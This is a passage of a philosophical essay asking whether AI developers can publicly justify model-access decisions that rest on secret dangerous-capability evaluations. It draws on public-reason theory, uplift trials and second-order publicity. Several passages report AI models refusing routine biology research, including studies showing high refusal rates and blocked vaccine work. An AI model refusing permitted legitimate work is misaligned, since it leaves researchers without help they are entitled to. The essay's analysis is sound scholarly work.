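# Secret AI Safety Evaluations and the Demand for Publicly Accessible Reasons

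## Why safety evidence is withheld and why that is a problem for public justification

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results affect who can use a model and for what. A company may keep the model from the public, release it but block certain kinds of request, or release it with few limits. In each case, it commonly publishes a conclusion but withholds some of the evidence, because details of the test could help someone cause the harm being tested for. Government bodies that test models face the same choice about what to publish. When evidence is withheld, the decision about access rests on methods, results or transcripts that the public cannot see.

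This kind of secrecy is hard to reconcile with a family of theories in political philosophy according to which power over people needs a justification that those people can examine.

### What public reason asks

Public reason is the view that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it to those subject to it, with reasons suited to a public whose members differ in religion and morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places the idea between two more familiar tests, consent and truth. A law can meet the public reason standard even if some citizens never agreed to it, but a ruler doesn't meet it just by being right.

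The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Rawls. His liberal principle of legitimacy holds that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Rawls*). They must be able to endorse it freely, and their endorsement does not count if they give it only because someone has withheld information from them. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) described public justification as "argument addressed to others", which draws on "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view".

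Most of the debate about public reason concerns the use of religious and philosophical premises, for example whether a legislator may vote for a law because scripture requires it. Secret safety evidence raises a different problem, because citizens share the relevant values and know how to judge the evidence but cannot see it. Preventing mass death is among the most widely shared values in politics, and Rawls counts the common defense and the general welfare among the political values. Citizens also do not need a particular creed to weigh a trial in which one group had an AI model and the other did not.

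Some philosophers state the demand as an accessibility requirement. A reason is public only if others can see that shared evaluative standards (norms of evidence, inference and value) justify it for the person who holds it, even if they reject it themselves. Philosophers disagree about how much a given citizen must be able to see, and after how much study.

Public reason may not apply to a company. Rawls addressed it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and he exempted the associations of civil society, which he called the background culture. He also reserved it for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A private firm that switches off its model's virology answers seems to fall outside both limits, and even a government order to do so may not concern constitutional essentials or basic justice.

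Other philosophers draw the boundary more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account, associated with Charles Larmore and Thomas Nagel, that covers every case in which one person or group coerces another, including private parties. Its entry *Public Justification* also treats coercion as the standard object of public justification. But declining to answer a question is hardly coercion, and neither is selling a product that makes an epidemic slightly more likely. Stone and Mittelstadt's (2024) definition of power fits these cases better. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, which discusses software that helps decide on loans, jobs and bail, they define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. They argue that a new relation of power needs legitimation whether a state or a firm holds it. On that definition, a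 developer has power over both the people it refuses and the people it puts at risk.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the history of social media, where platforms' usefulness to people never amounted to authority over them. But it uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning whether the public recognises power as justified. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against relying on this sense alone, since the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. Their warning matters for safety evaluations because a developer that controls the evidence can also influence what the public believes.

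Stone and Mittelstadt are sceptical that public reason is the right test for technical decisions. They argue that questions such as what level of risk is acceptable are too detailed, and that reasonable people will answer them differently even when they start from the same shared premises. This is a strong objection to using public reason to settle how much risk is acceptable, but a weaker one to the more modest demand that whoever decides should let others examine the grounds for the decision. People who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether they disagree about values or about facts.

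### Tests, uplift and hazardous results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, calls them a key component of the safety policies that AI companies have adopted. Companies usually report the results in a model report or system card, a document that accompanies the model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, describes risk thresholds that call for specific action once a model crosses them, and notes that consequential deployment decisions depend on these assessments.

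Some evaluations are benchmarks, sets of questions that testers put to the model. Others measure how people perform. In a human uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, often with random assignment. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists internet search, the open literature and community forums among these resources. Because uplift is measured against these resources, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook.

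A claim of "uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies whose performance improved, at what task, and compared with what alternative. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, distinguishes lone actors, who mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, from organised groups that can pool skills and use the same information to carry out operations. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The review also advises against comparing uplift figures directly across studies, because some used written questions and others used laboratory work.

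The details are usually withheld because they pose an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Even without instructions, showing that something is possible can encourage an imitator.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities produce information that is useful to attackers. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers have to write down a harmful task, decide what a correct solution looks like and record which requests got the model to supply it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers took steps to keep the grading rubric for their bioweapons trial from becoming a hazard itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a published test of what AI agents can do in biology, leaves out the prompt for a task named Screening Evasion.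 *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives aggregate results without operational detail. It concedes that even its headline finding, that people with little training can reach expert level with a model's help, draws attention to a lowered barrier, but argues that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

Computer security is an even clearer example of why developers withhold safety evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public. It had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other code, and 99 percent of them were still unpatched, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Publishing the full evidence of the model's abilities would therefore have given attackers working ways into other people's computers.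 But Anthropic had also not yet reported how many of the vulnerabilities had been validated, and that number would probably not help an attacker.

The danger of publishing safety evidence only partly explains why it is withheld. McCaslin and colleagues observe that model reports often omit basic facts about method, which they attribute partly to commercial schedules that leave little time for testing and review.

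### The conflict

The problem can now be put as an argument about a developer; the version for a government is the same.

1. Whoever exercises power over people owes them a justification by reasons they can assess.
2. A developer that restricts or releases a model exercises power over the people it refuses or puts at risk.
3. The decisive reason for its decision is the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation.
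4. People can assess that reason only if they can see the result in full, along with how the testers obtained it.
5. Publishing the result in full would be hazardous, and the developer should not do it.
6. So the people to whom the developer owes a justification cannot have it.

The developer may be right about the danger and right to keep quiet about it, but the person it refuses still has a complaint. As a parallel, Stone and Mittelstadt note that investing better than a friend, and wishing the friend well, does not give someone the right to manage the friend's money.

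A developer could avoid premise 3 by changing its reasons. It could block all detailed virology help as a precaution, whatever the tests found, and defend that policy publicly. Everyone could then assess the defence, but it could not rely on the test results, and a blanket precaution is much harder to defend to a vaccine laboratory than a restriction based on a measured danger.

Premise 4 looks too strong. Citizens rely on published science all the time without reading it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the place of expert testimony in public reason as an open question. But ordinary reliance on science is respectable because other specialists can read the paper, object to it and repeat the work. When a developer keeps its evidence secret, citizens can defer only to the party that made the decision. If premise 4 is false, it is because some arrangement short of full publication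 can restore enough of this outside checking.

Premise 5 is true of some details and false of others. It is also the premise developers have most reason to apply too broadly, because they can claim that disclosure would be hazardous whether they are withholding a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing sample size.

### Two claims that secret evidence can support

A developer can use the same kind of test to support the claim that a model is too dangerous to open or the claim that it is safe enough to release, and may keep the evidence for either claim secret. However, the developer owes the justifications for these two claims to different people.

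Developers owe the users they turn away reasons for the claim of danger. Many of these users have legitimate work to do. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes an attempt to design a Lassa fever vaccine, in consultation with three AI systems, after Nigeria's government called for one. The paper does not dispute that safeguards against biological harm are important, but it asks what should happen when they also restrict research that aims to prevent disease. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, models refused between 7% and 74% of 61 tasks that the company's experts had classed as routine research. LatchBio makes software for biologists and would presumably like models to answer, so its idea of "routine" may be generous, but the wide range means that the burden on a researcher depends heavily on which model she uses. Some of these refusals are deliberate policy.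 SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* has a category of dual-use questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public but answer for verified researchers. Members of the public who ask these questions in good faith are also owed a reason for the refusal.

Sometimes the evidence concerns the user rather than the model. NBC News, in a passage that Common Dreams reprinted, reported five cases in which Anthropic suspected that researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, or were hiding who and where they were. The company declined to say where any of the researchers were based, so outsiders had no way to check the accusation.

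The claim of safety is owed to everyone who bears the risk, including people who have never used the model or accepted any terms of service and who cannot opt out of an epidemic. It is also harder to establish than a claim of danger, for which one good demonstration may be enough. To show that a model is safe enough, testers need grounds for thinking that a more skilful or persistent user would also have failed, and a low score can mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Details of method therefore matter even more to someone judging a claim of safety.

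Two published reports illustrate claims that a model poses little additional risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a model's scores on tests of biological and chemical knowledge with those of openly available models of similar ability, and finds that it scores no higher. If the comparison holds, releasing the model adds little to existing danger, but this does not show that the model is harmless. The developers of Beam ran a small trial of whether novices planning to reconstruct a pandemic virus got more help from Beam than from another model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several, and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. There is some reason to doubt this conclusion, because a small, noisy trial often misses a real effect,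 and comparing two models cannot by itself show that neither helps. Readers can raise this objection only because the developers published the trial's weaknesses.

The developer's incentives also differ between the claims. A developer claiming that a model is safe is tempted to understate the risk, because release brings in revenue. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, the tobacco industry's research, and the five years for which Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx. A developer claiming that a model is dangerous can be tempted to overstate the risk. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous to release since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, and security experts took the new model's abilities seriously, though not all accepted the most alarming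 claims. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement and that the company put the model on sale, with guardrails, about two months later. This timing is consistent with a publicity motive, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic waiting until it had safeguards to add, and restricting a model costs sales in the meantime. The timing therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

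Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, concludes that the public should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim until someone independent has verified it. This is understandable given the companies' incentives, but the rule is cautious only when applied to claims of safety, because people who discount a claim of danger will be unprepared if the danger is real.

Developers often claim both that a model is dangerous and that restricted use of it is safe. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that the model is not available for general access. It also describes heavy use of the model inside the company and by certain customers, and says it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals of its own. The public had to take on trust both the model's danger and the safety of its restricted use.

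### An invented case

A hypothetical developer's model answers general questions about biology but refuses detailed help with virology. The developer added this safeguard against misuse because of one internal trial. In the trial, 12 of 30 novices (40%) completed a task with the model, compared with 4 of 30 (13%) without it. The model tripled the success rate, a gain of 27 percentage points, though with groups this small the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. The developer's only published description of the trial is the phrase "significant uplift".

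A virologist whose request the model has just refused learns little from that statement. It would be true of a rise from 5% to 90%, and also of a statistically detectable gain too small to matter in practice. She cannot tell whether the novices wrote a plan or did laboratory work, what the people without the model were allowed to use, or why a result about novices should determine what the model tells her. The developer has since blocked the help that the trial measured, and her neighbour, who has no interest in virology but wants to avoid infection, wants to know whether the block works.

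There are three main proposals for giving these two people something better without publishing the task itself. The developer could publish a redacted summary, which describes the withheld evidence without the hazardous or confidential details. It could let an independent reviewer from outside the company see the evidence and report on it. Or a government safety institute that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could examine the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend combining these approaches. The developer would leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, which may be one of these institutes, and print that party's statement alongside the results.

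## Choosing the standard of accessibility a justification must meet

Whether a redacted summary, an independent reviewer or a government institute could satisfy the virologist and her neighbour depends on what makes a reason public. The usual classification of answers comes from Kevin Vallier, a philosopher who wants public reason to leave more room for religious citizens than Rawls did.

### Three standards

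Vallier separates a reason from the evaluative standards by which people judge it. In the invented case, the developer's reason for blocking detailed virology help is that a trial showed the model makes novices much better at a dangerous task. The evaluative standards include norms about comparison groups and sample sizes, and about how to weigh an epidemic against a delayed vaccine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines three possible requirements in these terms, for a reason that some person A offers for or against a coercive law:

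- Shareability: members of the public regard the reason as justified for every one of them, including A, by common evaluative standards.
- Accessibility: members of the public regard the reason as justified for A, by common evaluative standards.
- Intelligibility: members of the public regard the reason as justified for A, by A's own evaluative standards.

"Justified" sets a low bar here. Badano and Bonotti (2020) report in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that Vallier counts a person as justified in holding a reason if she makes no "gross epistemic error" in affirming it. He gives no examples, so they suggest some: overlooking a counterexample to a generalisation, mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one, or forgetting a value that plainly matters. A developer would make an error of this kind if it never considered how its block would hinder vaccine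 research.

Suppose the developer published its whole trial. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 27-point gain runs from about 5 to about 48 points. One careful reader concludes that even the low end is too much when the possible harm is an epidemic, while another concludes that 60 people are too few to justify refusing every virologist in the world. Neither has made a mistake, so the developer's reason isn't shareable even when fully disclosed. Badano and Bonotti find the same pattern throughout science. Climate scientists agree that human emissions warm the planet, but they disagree about the time frame and about how much adaptation can achieve in each region. Rawls came close to requiring shareability when he accepted scientific conclusions only where they are uncontroversial. Badano and Bonotti think he was wrong, because this condition would exclude most of the science that lawmakers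 need. If reasons often fail to be shareable even when fully disclosed, shareability is a poor test of what is lost through secrecy.

The fully published trial would easily meet the accessibility requirement. The virologist could think the trial too small and still grant that the developer had reasoned competently from it. This is possible only if their common standards are fairly abstract. Badano and Bonotti take this point from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who observed that people who agreed on all the facts and on exact trade-offs between values would have nothing left to disagree about. The virologist and the developer can agree that a trial needs a comparison group and that both safety and research matter. If they also had to agree on how many delayed vaccines a given reduction in risk is worth, accessibility would become the same as shareability.

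Intelligibility requires less. If the developer held that any measurable uplift on any biological task justifies a total block, the virologist could reject that rule as absurd and still see that the developer had followed it.

But the developer has not published its trial, so the virologist has only the phrase "significant uplift" to go on. On this evidence, the reason fails all three tests, because each requires members of the public to regard it as justified at least for the developer, and they cannot judge that without knowing what the developer found. The virologist would need to know what the developer measured even to check whether it had followed its own eccentric rule. Without that information, she cannot call the reason unjustified either.

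### The dispute over accessibility

Accessibility is the most common of the three standards, but Vallier (2011) criticizes it in *Against Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. He takes it to mean that public reasons must be open to criticism and evaluation by reasonable people. One of his objections is that it admits the religious reasons its defenders hoped to exclude. Natural theology argues for the existence of God from reason alone, and reasonable people can follow its arguments without finding an obvious error. He also objects that accessibility excludes too much. A review of his 2014 book *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his view that barring reasons which make sense by a citizen's own standards damages that citizen's integrity and takes too narrow a view of reasonable disagreement. He would settle for intelligibility,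 which he thinks follows from the idea of reasoning from another person's standpoint.

Badano and Bonotti answer that when the public finds a reason good only by its holder's private standards, it has shown that the reason is private. To deal with natural theology, they add to accessibility the condition that people who share a standard must also agree about where it applies. For example, a follower of Kant may use conceptual analysis every day but deny that it can establish anything about the supernatural, so she and the natural theologian share no standard on that subject.

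Dangerous-capability evaluations seem able to meet the added condition even when people dispute their methods. A critic could accept randomised trials in general but deny that a trial of novices on a stand-in task shows anything about real attackers. Badano and Bonotti discuss a similar dispute in medicine, between researchers who want evidence about physiological mechanisms to count in establishing causes and others who rely on the statistical results of randomised trials. They argue that both camps judge theories by the five virtues that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The critic's objection to the novice trial is likewise about accuracy, which the developer also cares about. Few people would say that the risk of a biological attack lies entirely beyond empirical inquiry, as some agnostics say of God.

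Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, agrees with Vallier that citizens may support a law for different reasons, including religious ones, but argues that they still need shared standards of inference and evidence. His example is a citizen who rejects a ban on littering because he believes that litter raises property values, helps the environment and never endangers anyone. When asked for evidence, he cites his intuitions. If standards of evidence are personal, his fellow citizens have no ground for saying that he lacks a good reason to reject the ban. They would also have no ground for objecting to a developer that blocked virology because its founder had a bad feeling about viruses.

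In *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, Wong (2022) defends an accessibility requirement for public officials. He argues that citizens own political power together and that officials hold it in trust for them. He imagines Ada and Ben, who co-own a grocery store and take turns buying its stock. Ada buys several large boxes of ice cream and explains that she loves chocolate ice cream. Ben may not mind, because he happens to like another flavour of the same brand, but Ada has still spent the store's money as if it were hers. If she had said that customers nearby buy a lot of ice cream, Ben could have disagreed, but he would have known that she was buying for the store.

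Now suppose Ada says that a customer survey supports the purchase but that she cannot show it to Ben. This is the right kind of reason, since Ben knows how to judge a survey, and Ada may well be acting for the store. But Ben can't tell whether the survey is any good, or even whether it exists, and he has no more control over how she spends their money than he had when she cited her taste.

Another philosopher, Brian Carey, has proposed replacing accessibility with honesty. On his principle, as Wong reports it, a person may offer any reason so long as she declares whether she believes it is a public reason sufficient to support her proposal. A developer could comply by saying, "Our reason is a trial you cannot see, and we do not claim that telling you this is enough." That would be better than the bare phrase "significant uplift", because the virologist would at least know how little she had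 been told. Wong objects that being honest about disrespect does not make it respectful. Carey's account is still useful here because it counts withholding information as manipulation when a person does it because she thinks the information would lead someone to the "wrong" conclusion. By that definition, a developer manipulates its readers if it withholds the sample size because they would then doubt the result, but not if it withholds a protocol because attackers could follow it.

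Tyndal's reply matters most for safety evidence because it doesn't depend on any view about religion or who owns political power. Without shared standards of evidence, nobody outside the company could criticise a safety claim. That is a good reason to keep the accessibility requirement and ask how far people can meet it when they lack either training or access.

### Could have studied, or could have been admitted

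Even when nothing is secret, most people lack the training to follow a virology paper. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon has argued that a politics confined to common-sense reasoning would have to exclude expert judgement. Badano and Bonotti respond with a distinction from the philosopher Christopher Eberle. A reason is actually accessible if citizens can assess it as they are now. It is accessible in principle if they could have assessed it after putting their time, energy and ordinary abilities into learning the subject. Laypeople cannot judge most scientific work because they specialised in something else, and a complex society needs people to specialise.

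Badano and Bonotti keep this imagined citizen close to the real one. She has normal intelligence and no special gift for mathematics. She needs only a passive grasp of the field, enough to see whether a specialist has applied its methods without gross error. She doesn't have to discover anything herself. Badano and Bonotti agree with Vallier that we should not ascribe reasons to Newton on the basis of Einstein's physics, but a history teacher alive today could have learned that physics from others if she had chosen to.

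On this reading, the reasons a developer gives in a technical report still count as public, because the neighbour could have learned enough virology and statistics to check the report.

A defender of secret evidence can try to extend this argument to the file. The virologist could have become a reviewer whom the developer trusts with it, and her neighbour could have become a virologist and then a reviewer. Either could then have read the full results and judged whether they were convincing. The neighbour has actually read neither the file nor any climate science. If climate science is still public for her because she could have chosen a different career, perhaps the file is too.

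But the virologist cannot gain access to the file through further study. She might be as competent as a colleague she trained with, whom the developer later hired to review the trial, and still be unable to see the results only because she lacks permission. Eberle's distinction was not designed to address that barrier.

The developer, or a body working with it, also decides who gets permission to read the file, so the party that owes the justification may choose who checks it. Climate scientists can't stop a student from learning their field, because if one university rejects her, she can apply to another or learn from a library. But if the developer or a government excluded citizens of certain countries from reviewing, a person born in one of them might never be able to read the file, whatever training or career they pursued.

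The number of readers also matters, though less than it first seems. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so a developer can let any one of many qualified people read the file, but not all of them. Not everyone can become a climate scientist either, because someone has to do the other jobs, but that limit comes from people's time and not from any harm in everyone learning the science. Letting everyone read the file would amount to publishing it.

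A limit in Vallier's own theory rules out the extension. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he ascribes information to an idealised citizen based on how relevant it is and how hard it is to collect and process. The trial is highly relevant to the virologist, and she could process the information in an afternoon, but she cannot collect it. Badano and Bonotti accept this limit and quote Vallier's remark that we cannot ascribe reasons to citizens on the basis of "information they cannot possibly collect". Their defence of science therefore does not support secret evidence. The virologist might try to collect the information by repeating the trial, but she would need the unblocked model and the withheld task, and reconstructing both would recreate the hazard.

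Some theorists idealise further, imagining citizens who have all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have a justifying reason even if nobody has presented it to her. Together, these ideas would make secrecy harmless to public justification, because a fully informed virologist would endorse any decision that the hidden evidence supported. Almost any correct decision would then be publicly justified, although public reason was supposed to require more of the powerful than being correct. The encyclopedia reports Nicholas Wolterstorff's complaint that it is patronising to coerce someone on the basis of what an idealised version of her would accept. His complaint is especially apt when the real person differs from the ideal one mainly because someone has refused to show her a document.

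It makes sense, then, to treat missing education and missing evidence differently. In-principle accessibility is a fair test of whether a developer's methods are too technical, but it should not be used to treat outsiders as if they had information they were refused. A developer meets the accessibility requirement if an outsider with the relevant training could judge whether its reasoning contains a gross error, using only what the developer has published and what she has good public grounds to believe. This is close to a definition Tyndal adopts from the philosopher Robert Audi, which requires that rational adults be able to appraise a reason "in the light of facts to which they have access".

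### Four ways to resist the conclusion

A developer that still wants to rely on withheld evidence has four main ways to argue that its decision can be publicly justified.

The developer could adopt a looser standard, such as intelligibility. This would help it very little, because the public cannot tell whether a hidden result satisfies even the developer's own standards. The looser standard would also apply to critics, making their objections easier to justify. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vallier requires lawmakers to repeal a law if members of the public have sufficient intelligible reason to reject it. Anyone can understand the virologist's objection that she has legitimate work to do and nobody has shown her why she must go without help. Tyndal warns that without shared standards there would be almost no limit on the reasons that could defeat a proposal.

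A developer could insist that in-principle access is enough, even when it depends on someone's permission, but this would justify too much. Any intelligence agency that vetted a few outsiders could claim that all its secrets were public reasons, since anyone might have been among those it vetted. A developer could make the claim more respectable by publishing its criteria for reviewers, accepting applications from anyone qualified and letting another body choose. These changes would help, mainly by giving people more reason to believe the reviewers, but a virologist who wasn't chosen would still not have seen the trial.

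A more promising approach is for the developer to offer a different reason. It could say "a competent virologist with no stake in our company read the whole trial and found that it supports our conclusion" instead of "our trial found a large uplift". Everyone can see this statement, and people already share standards for judging witnesses, such as whether the witness knows the subject, saw the evidence and stands to gain from her answer. These standards are difficult to apply, though, when people cannot see the evidence she relied on.

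The debate about religion bears on this proposal. Vallier argued that the Pope's testimony about God is accessible because natural theology offers arguments that he is a reliable source. Badano and Bonotti replied that the case for religious testimony then adds nothing to the case for natural theology, and fails if natural theology is inaccessible. A reviewer's testimony likewise depends on the public evidence that she is reliable. If the developer chose her, paid her and edited her statement, there may be little such evidence.

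Even with excellent testimony, the citizen learns that a good reason exists but not what it is, so she cannot notice a mistake that the reviewer missed. The reviewer's expertise also covers only part of the decision. The reviewer can confirm the novices' results and that the task resembled a real one, but she has no special authority to say that the gain justifies turning away a vaccine laboratory. The developer has to defend that judgement in public.

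Finally, the developer could rest its decision only on public evidence, such as published benchmarks, other people's uplift studies and the severity of epidemics. Of the four options, only this one meets the accessibility requirement without relying on anyone's word. But it raises a question of sincerity, because an argument from public evidence can look like a pretext if the secret trial is what persuaded the developer. Rawls thought people should sincerely believe that everyone can reasonably be expected to endorse the values behind their political views. Jonathan Quong, whose theory Tyndal criticises, makes sincerity a principle, under which a person may endorse a proposal only if he reasonably believes that he and his fellow citizens are justified in endorsing it.

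Rawls let religious citizens argue from their faith in public as long as they eventually gave sufficient public reasons for the same policy. This suggests that a developer may take its secret trial seriously if the public evidence is sufficient on its own. One test is whether the developer would have imposed the same block if it had never run the trial.

The greater problem with relying only on public evidence is that the developer must ignore things it knows. Suppose the public evidence suggests that a model is harmless, but a private trial shows that it triples novices' success at a dangerous task. A developer that confined itself to public evidence would release the model. If instead the public evidence were alarming and the private trial reassuring, the developer would refuse researchers help it could safely have given. Needless refusals do real damage, but a developer can reverse them,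 whereas it cannot undo an epidemic. Public evidence can therefore be enough to justify caution, but not to justify a release when the developer has private evidence of danger.

A developer may have to decide even if none of these approaches gives it a complete justification. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Religious Convictions in Liberal Politics*, a review of Eberle's 2002 book, distinguishes two duties. The principle of pursuit requires a citizen to seek a public justification for the coercive laws he favours, and the principle of restraint requires him not to support such a law if he lacks one. Restraint makes sense when there is a neutral position to fall back on, but the developer doesn't have one. If it keeps the block, it refuses the virologist, and if it lifts the block, it may endanger her neighbour. Many liberals place the burden of proof on whoever interferes with liberty,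 but the virologist and the neighbour can each claim to suffer the interference. Wong similarly argues that a citizen who votes for religious reasons to defeat a same-sex marriage law forces nobody to do anything, yet helps maintain a system that already treats some people unjustly. A rule of restraint therefore gives the developer no usable advice, but it can still follow a duty of pursuit by looking for the fullest justification it can safely give and openly defending the rule by which it decides what to leave out.

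### Whether a company owes public reasons

All of this assumes that a company owes the public such reasons. Rawls's own view exempts an AI developer on two grounds, since it is not a public official and virology answers are not constitutional essentials. Later philosophers have extended his theory past both limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong applies public justification to ordinary laws. Gaus and Chad Van Schoelandt apply it to the moral demands people make of one another, even when nobody enforces them. Colin Bird extends it to legislation that coerces no one but affects citizens' status, such as a law defining an optional national pledge. Other theorists broaden coercion to include structural coercion, and this extension comes closest to a developer's case. If every capable model refused the same question, a small laboratory might be in much the same position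 as if the law had forbidden the help, even though a refusal is not a command.

The arguments against including companies are strong, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, public reason starts from the idea that nobody is naturally subject to another person's authority. A developer that declines to answer a question claims control over its own product, not authority over the person who asked. Wong's grocery store example also seems to support the company. Ada owes Ben her reasons because he co-owns the business, but the story doesn't give her the same duty to a customer who would have preferred vanilla. By the same reasoning, a developer's managers would owe their reasons to its owners, but not to the virologist, who is only a customer.

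The case for including companies depends on their influence. Wong leaves ordinary citizens out of his argument because they have little effect on political outcomes compared with officials. The duties Vallier describes also become stricter as power grows. In the summary by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, citizens have practically no duty to hold back private reasons, since their advocacy rarely changes anything. Legislators should vote only for laws that they justifiably believe to be publicly justified. Judges must give reasons that everyone can share, because their rulings authorise or prohibit coercion in later cases. If duties grow with influence, a developer whose refusal rule applies to every user of a popular model looks more like a legislator than a private citizen.

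Influence alone cannot oblige a company to justify its decisions by public reasons. A supermarket chain affects what millions of people eat, but nobody thinks it must justify its choice of biscuits that way. The stakes also matter, as does whether people can opt out. The virologist can try another model, which might well help her, because refusal rates for routine biology differed widely among the models LatchBio tested. She would lose that option if developers agreed on a common safeguard. Her neighbour has no such option because he cannot opt out of an epidemic. The argument for treating a company like a public authority is therefore considerably stronger when the company claims that a model is safe to release than when it refuses one kind of request.

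But if a law requires the safeguard, an official is using public power to control what the developer offers and, through the developer, what the virologist can learn, so the official owes both of them accessible reasons. Under Rawls's narrow view, most such laws would be exempt from this demand because they don't touch constitutional essentials, but under Quong's they would be subject to it. The official cannot meet this duty by citing a company's secret trial, just as Ada could not justify her purchase by citing a survey that a wholesaler had described to her but that neither she nor Ben had seen.

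How much justification the developer owes under such a law depends on how much the law leaves the developer to decide. If a statute lists the topics that a model must refuse, legislators have to defend the list and the developer merely complies. If the statute requires "adequate" safeguards and lets the developer decide what is adequate, the developer decides what a coercive rule requires. It then exercises power on the public's behalf, and Wong's argument about trustees applies to it much as it applies to an official.

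A developer acting without a legal requirement probably has no strict duty of public reason towards the virologist, at least while she can go elsewhere. Its position towards her neighbour is harder to defend, because it asks the neighbour to live with a risk based on a claim that the model is safe. Whether or not the company resembles a government, the neighbour has no reason to accept that claim unless she, or someone she has good grounds to trust, can assess the evidence for it.

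## Justifying the secrecy itself by a public rule

A developer that cannot publish its trial can still publish the rule by which it decides what to withhold, and defend that rule with reasons that anyone can assess. In the invented case, the virologist would not see the task the novices attempted, but she could read and dispute a rule such as "we withhold details that would help someone carry out a biological attack". Legal scholars have proposed something similar for governments. *Secret Law* (2018) includes among its principles for reform that public rules should govern secret law and that there should be no secrets about its scope.

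### From Kant to "second-order publicity"

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it fails Kant's test if announcing it would defeat the purpose of acting on it.

A developer can announce that it withholds attack details, because knowing this doesn't help attackers get them. But announcing that it withholds any result that would make customers doubt the product would defeat that policy, because customers would then read every gap in a report as bad news. Kant's publicity test distinguishes these two policies well, but an outsider can't use it to find out which one the developer is following.

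Kant did not think that passing the test proved a policy just, since someone with enough power doesn't need to hide his principles. A developer without serious competitors could announce that it publishes only what it likes and lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a test of hypothetical publicity, because a maxim passes if its holder could disclose it, even if she never does. It contrasts Kant with the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that people should keep this opinion itself fairly quiet. On Sidgwick's view, a developer might do the most good by hiding even its rule for hiding things. That might be defensible as ethics, but it cannot be a public justification, because it leaves the public nothing to assess.

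The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask for actual publicity. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), they argue that secrecy is not justified just because a policy needs it. Whether secrecy is necessary, and in what form, must be "itself the subject of public deliberation". Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) starts from a dilemma: some democratic policies would fail if officials revealed them, but citizens cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why. His solution is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Mokrosinska's *Why states have no right to privacy, but may be entitled to secrecy* (2018) explains that this requires officials to admit that they are keeping something secret, give their reasons in general terms, and disclose the process for adopting and pursuing secret policies. Citizens who know a government's anti-terrorism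 policy and its rules for classifying intelligence can then accept or reject the secrecy of a programme without seeing its details.

By this standard, the developer in the invented case has done very little. It has admitted that a trial exists but has not said why it is withholding the details or who decided to.

### Secrets people know about and secrets they don't

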